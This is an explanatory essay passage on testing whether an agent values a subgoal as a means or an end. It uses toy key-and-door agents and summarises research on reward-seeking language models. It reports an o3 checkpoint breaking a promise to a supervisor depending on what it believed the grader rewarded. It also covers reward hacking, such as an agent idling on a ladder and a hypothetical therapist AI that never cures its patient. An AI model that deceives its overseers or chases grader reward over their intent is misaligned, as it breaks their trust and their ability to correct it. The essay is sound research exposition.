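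The most serious difficulty is that the tester has to supply a reward. Suppose the tester gives reward only for reaching the door and lets agent B make some trips of its own. Each key trip now returns 6.56 instead of 10.56, and after five of them B's estimate for the key route falls below 9. B gives up the key sooner than A did because the test has changed its reward function, but the tester may conclude that B had been mistaken all along. One check is to make a copy of the agent repeat only key trips under the same rewards. A copy of A would keep its estimate of 6.56 and go on fetching the key, while a copy of B would stop.

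With a neural network, even this check may be inconclusive, because training on one route can change how the network responds to the other. If the agent is a language model trained by policy gradient, each forced trial directly changes the probability of an action. The same update corrects an old habit and rewards a new one, and the model may contain no record that distinguishes the two effects.

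### Tolls

The tester could instead subtract a penalty from the reward at the start of the key route, and raise it until the agent stops fetching the key. A keeps fetching the key until the penalty exceeds 6.56, because it estimates the value of the alternative as zero. B stops once the penalty exceeds 1.56, because it correctly estimates that going straight to the door yields 9. A therefore tolerates a penalty more than four times as large, even though only B values keys.

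| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced direct trips | Switches after 13 | Never switches |
| Toll of 1 | Keeps fetching the key | Keeps fetching the key |
| Toll of 3 | Keeps fetching the key | Switches after 7 paid trips |
| Toll of 7 | Switches after 27 paid trips | Switches after 3 paid trips |
| Toll of 7, later lifted | Stays on the direct route | Stays on the direct route |

The last row is misleading in a different way. After the toll of 7 has driven both agents to the door, A learns that the direct route is worth 9 and has no reason to go back. B's estimate for the key route is now 8.66, left over from when it was paying the toll. Once the tester lifts the toll, that route is worth 10.56 to B again, but B no longer takes it, so the estimate stays uncorrected, as A's was at the start. An onlooker would say that B had lost interest in keys. Two forced trips along the key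 route would bring B back to it. Once A had made enough direct trips to learn their value, it would stay with the door however many key trips the tester forced.

A toll measures the gap between two estimates, so it gives the key's value only if those estimates are right. The tester should run the forced trials first, so that the estimates are corrected before the toll is applied. B then gives up the key at a toll of 1.56. Adding the 2.44 lost to the detour gives the key's correct value, 4.

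Running both tests also identifies the agent mentioned earlier that has an aversion worth −9 to arriving without a key. It resists the toll as long as A does, and forced trials affect it no more than they affect B. By the same calculation, having the key instead of lacking it is worth 6.56 + 2.44 = 9 to this agent. The tests can't show whether it likes keys or dislikes being without one, because the two always go together in this environment.

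### Telling the agent what it doesn't know

The shopper in the earlier example put back his car keys when he heard on the radio that the chocolate was gone. A similar test for an agent is to tell it that the door is open. The test doesn't work on agent A, whose table can't represent that information, but it suits language models and agents that plan. If the agent stops fetching the key, it probably valued the key only as a means. If it accepts that the door is open and fetches the key anyway, it may value the key as an end, or it may be failing to act on what it knows.

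A model may not believe what it reads in a prompt. It may take "the door is open" as a hint to skip the key, or recognise the sentence as part of a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, try to avoid these problems by changing a model's beliefs through training. They want to know whether a model does what its users and developers intend or what it expects the grader (the automated process that scores its outputs in training) to reward. Normally both lead to the same behaviour, so the problem is like that of A and B.

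Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The researchers set both copies ordinary coding tasks and compare how often each style appears. The documents never show a model acting on the preferences, because otherwise the copies might just imitate what they had read.

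Teaching a model a belief about only one party didn't work. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. A model might likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and follow the grader to serve them. Teaching the model that the two parties want conflicting things removes this explanation.

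The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which sided slightly more with the grader than with users in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model.

They then tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't easily finish the job without it.

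| Belief taught to the model | Early checkpoint breaks its promise | Late checkpoint breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

When the late checkpoint kept its promises, it seems to have done so mostly for instrumental reasons, because it believed the grader rewarded keeping them. The early checkpoint's smaller gap might mean that its honesty depended less on the grader, or that it absorbed the documents less well. Højmark and colleagues examined the second possibility and several others, and concluded that none adequately explained the change.

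The conclusions are about the original model, but the fine-tuned copies are new models, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. In this task, both fine-tuned versions of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the original had, and the researchers suspect that documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. A null result would also be hard to interpret, because models often failed to recall the implanted facts in complicated tasks. More capable models may notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs. The evidence about how this tendency grows comes from a single training run.

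The method shows which facts the model's behaviour depends on, but not what the model ultimately wants. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or only because approval protects it from being modified. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish these cases. To separate them, one would have to change the model's belief about what approval leads to and see whether it still sought approval.

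They also raise the reverse of the worry about agent B. Developers usually train against bad behaviour when they find it. If the model seeks reward, this training may change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards in such situations, not its goal. A change in behaviour after retraining is therefore weak evidence either way about what the model ultimately values.

### Reading the values inside

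Someone with access to agent A's table can see that the direct route has an estimated value of 0, and a single trip to the door will show that the estimate is wrong. With a neural network, the tester also has to find out whether the numbers inside it determine what the agent does.

Langosco and colleagues studied CoinRun agents that had learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin had always been against a wall. Each agent had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the value of each situation, and the two were trained together. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

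One would guess from these estimates that the agent wanted to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall but had not yet passed through it, so an agent acting on that estimate would have stopped there or come back. But the agent went straight through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

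The critic's high estimate at the wall was a wrong prediction of reward, like agent A's low estimate for the direct route. But it can't explain what the agent did, because this kind of actor doesn't use the critic's estimates to choose moves. The critic affects the actor only through training updates, so correcting its estimate in a frozen agent would not change the agent's behaviour. Agent A, by contrast, chooses moves directly from its table, so changing the 0 to a 9 would send it straight to the door.

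A tester can also look for beliefs. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct a language model's picture of a grid from its internal activity. The most successful kind identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid would have been right for the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal.

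That percentage probably includes some coincidences, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are equally good. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues then altered the model's internal activity to see whether its moves would change. Editing one layer at a time had no effect at the positions they had been reading from. The moves changed only when they edited all layers at once, at certain positions in the text. A probe can therefore recover information from a model without showing that the model uses it in that form.

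### When a means becomes part of the reward

More experience fixes A but doesn't help B, whose estimates are already right. B would become much worse if the environment let it collect the key's reward repeatedly. If B could put the key down and pick it up again every two steps, for the same reward each time, doing so would be worth 4/(1 − 0.9²), or about 21, and B would never go to the door.

Marklund and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) study the causes and consequences of such reward functions. By their definition, a reward function confuses means with ends if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals (1 − β)r + βV. Here r is the true reward, V is the value including all expected future reward, and β is greater than 0.

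In their three-state environment, the agent gets a reward of −1 in an instrumental state on its way to the goal. If the goal's reward is 20, and after each success the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state to try again, the intended policy averages about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer's reward function is correct except that it assigns the instrumental state slightly more than 0.2, which is 1% of the goal's reward. The agent then gets more reward under that function by staying in the instrumental state, where its true reward is −1 per step. An agent with perfect value estimates would stay there, so no amount of exploration would prevent it.

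The danger arises only if states with high reward are hard to revisit and other states are easy to revisit and look valuable but give less reward than average. Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Under a reward function learned from human feedback, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to value short periods without compulsive behaviour. It could keep producing these periods indefinitely and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would no longer need it.

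Human choices can introduce this fault because the usual method of reward learning assumes that people who compare two short clips prefer the one with more reward. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a model in which people also count what they expect to happen after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a person chooses this way and each clip shows a single step, the method learns the person's value function and treats it as the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the reward and the value function.

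The proof holds for whatever values the person has in mind, including mistaken ones. If an evaluator favours clips that end with the key in hand only because nobody has told them the door is unlocked, they have made agent A's mistake. The agent trained on their judgments then gets agent B's reward. A radio report could still correct the evaluator, but the trained agent could learn everything about the door and still fetch the key.

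### Three views of a frozen subgoal

These tests mostly rely on the agent being able to learn or take in new information, and many deployed agents can do neither. At least three positions are defensible on what to say about an agent like A after its designer has frozen it.

Treating frozen A's subgoal as a terminal value works well for predicting what A will do, but poorly as an account of its ends. Nothing that happens at the door will ever stop A from fetching the key, so anyone who has to work alongside it should make the same plans as for an agent that wants keys, and may reasonably feel that any further question about its values is idle. But as Armstrong and Mindermann's reward-maximising planner shows, any fixed behaviour is optimal for a reward function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so the same reasoning would make each of the five steps to the door as much an end as the key.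 It would also imply that A acquired a new end when its designer switched off learning and would lose it when someone switched learning back on, although the numbers in its table were the same throughout.

The definition used so far supports a second position, that the key remains a means if correct evidence would stop the agent from pursuing it. A shopper who is out of radio range and hasn't heard that the supermarket is ruined will still carry the car keys there, but this doesn't show that the shopper values the keys for their own sake. A designer can also use the definition to decide what to repair. Frozen A needs more experience, while frozen B needs a different reward function, and swapping the remedies would waste time.

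The weakness of this view is that "would" has to refer to some way of learning, and a frozen agent has none of its own. Retraining on only the door's reward removes B's pursuit of the key after five trips, so the definition works only if the reward function stays the same. That condition is clear for agents A and B because someone wrote down a reward function for each. A language model may have been trained in several ways with different graders, and it is much less clear which training would count as correcting its estimates and which as giving it new ends.

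On the third view, the distinction doesn't apply to stored values, because means and ends belong to plans. Suppose someone overwrites frozen A's estimates with B's, 10.56 and 9. The two agents are now identical, and inspecting them could not show that one of them values keys. If learning resumes with each agent's original reward function, B carries on as before, while A's estimate for the key route falls towards 6.56, and after five trips A goes straight to the door. This difference comes from the reward functions rather than the stored values, and reward functions don't affect what a frozen agent does.

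This seems right about frozen tables, and it explains why the first two views can disagree about frozen A while predicting the same behaviour. It is less convincing for agents that represent facts separately from what they do about them. When researchers changed what the late o3 checkpoint believed about its grader, the rate at which it broke its promises went from 9% to 87%. Whether that model kept a promise depended on what it expected to follow, and a tester could detect this by changing the expectation.
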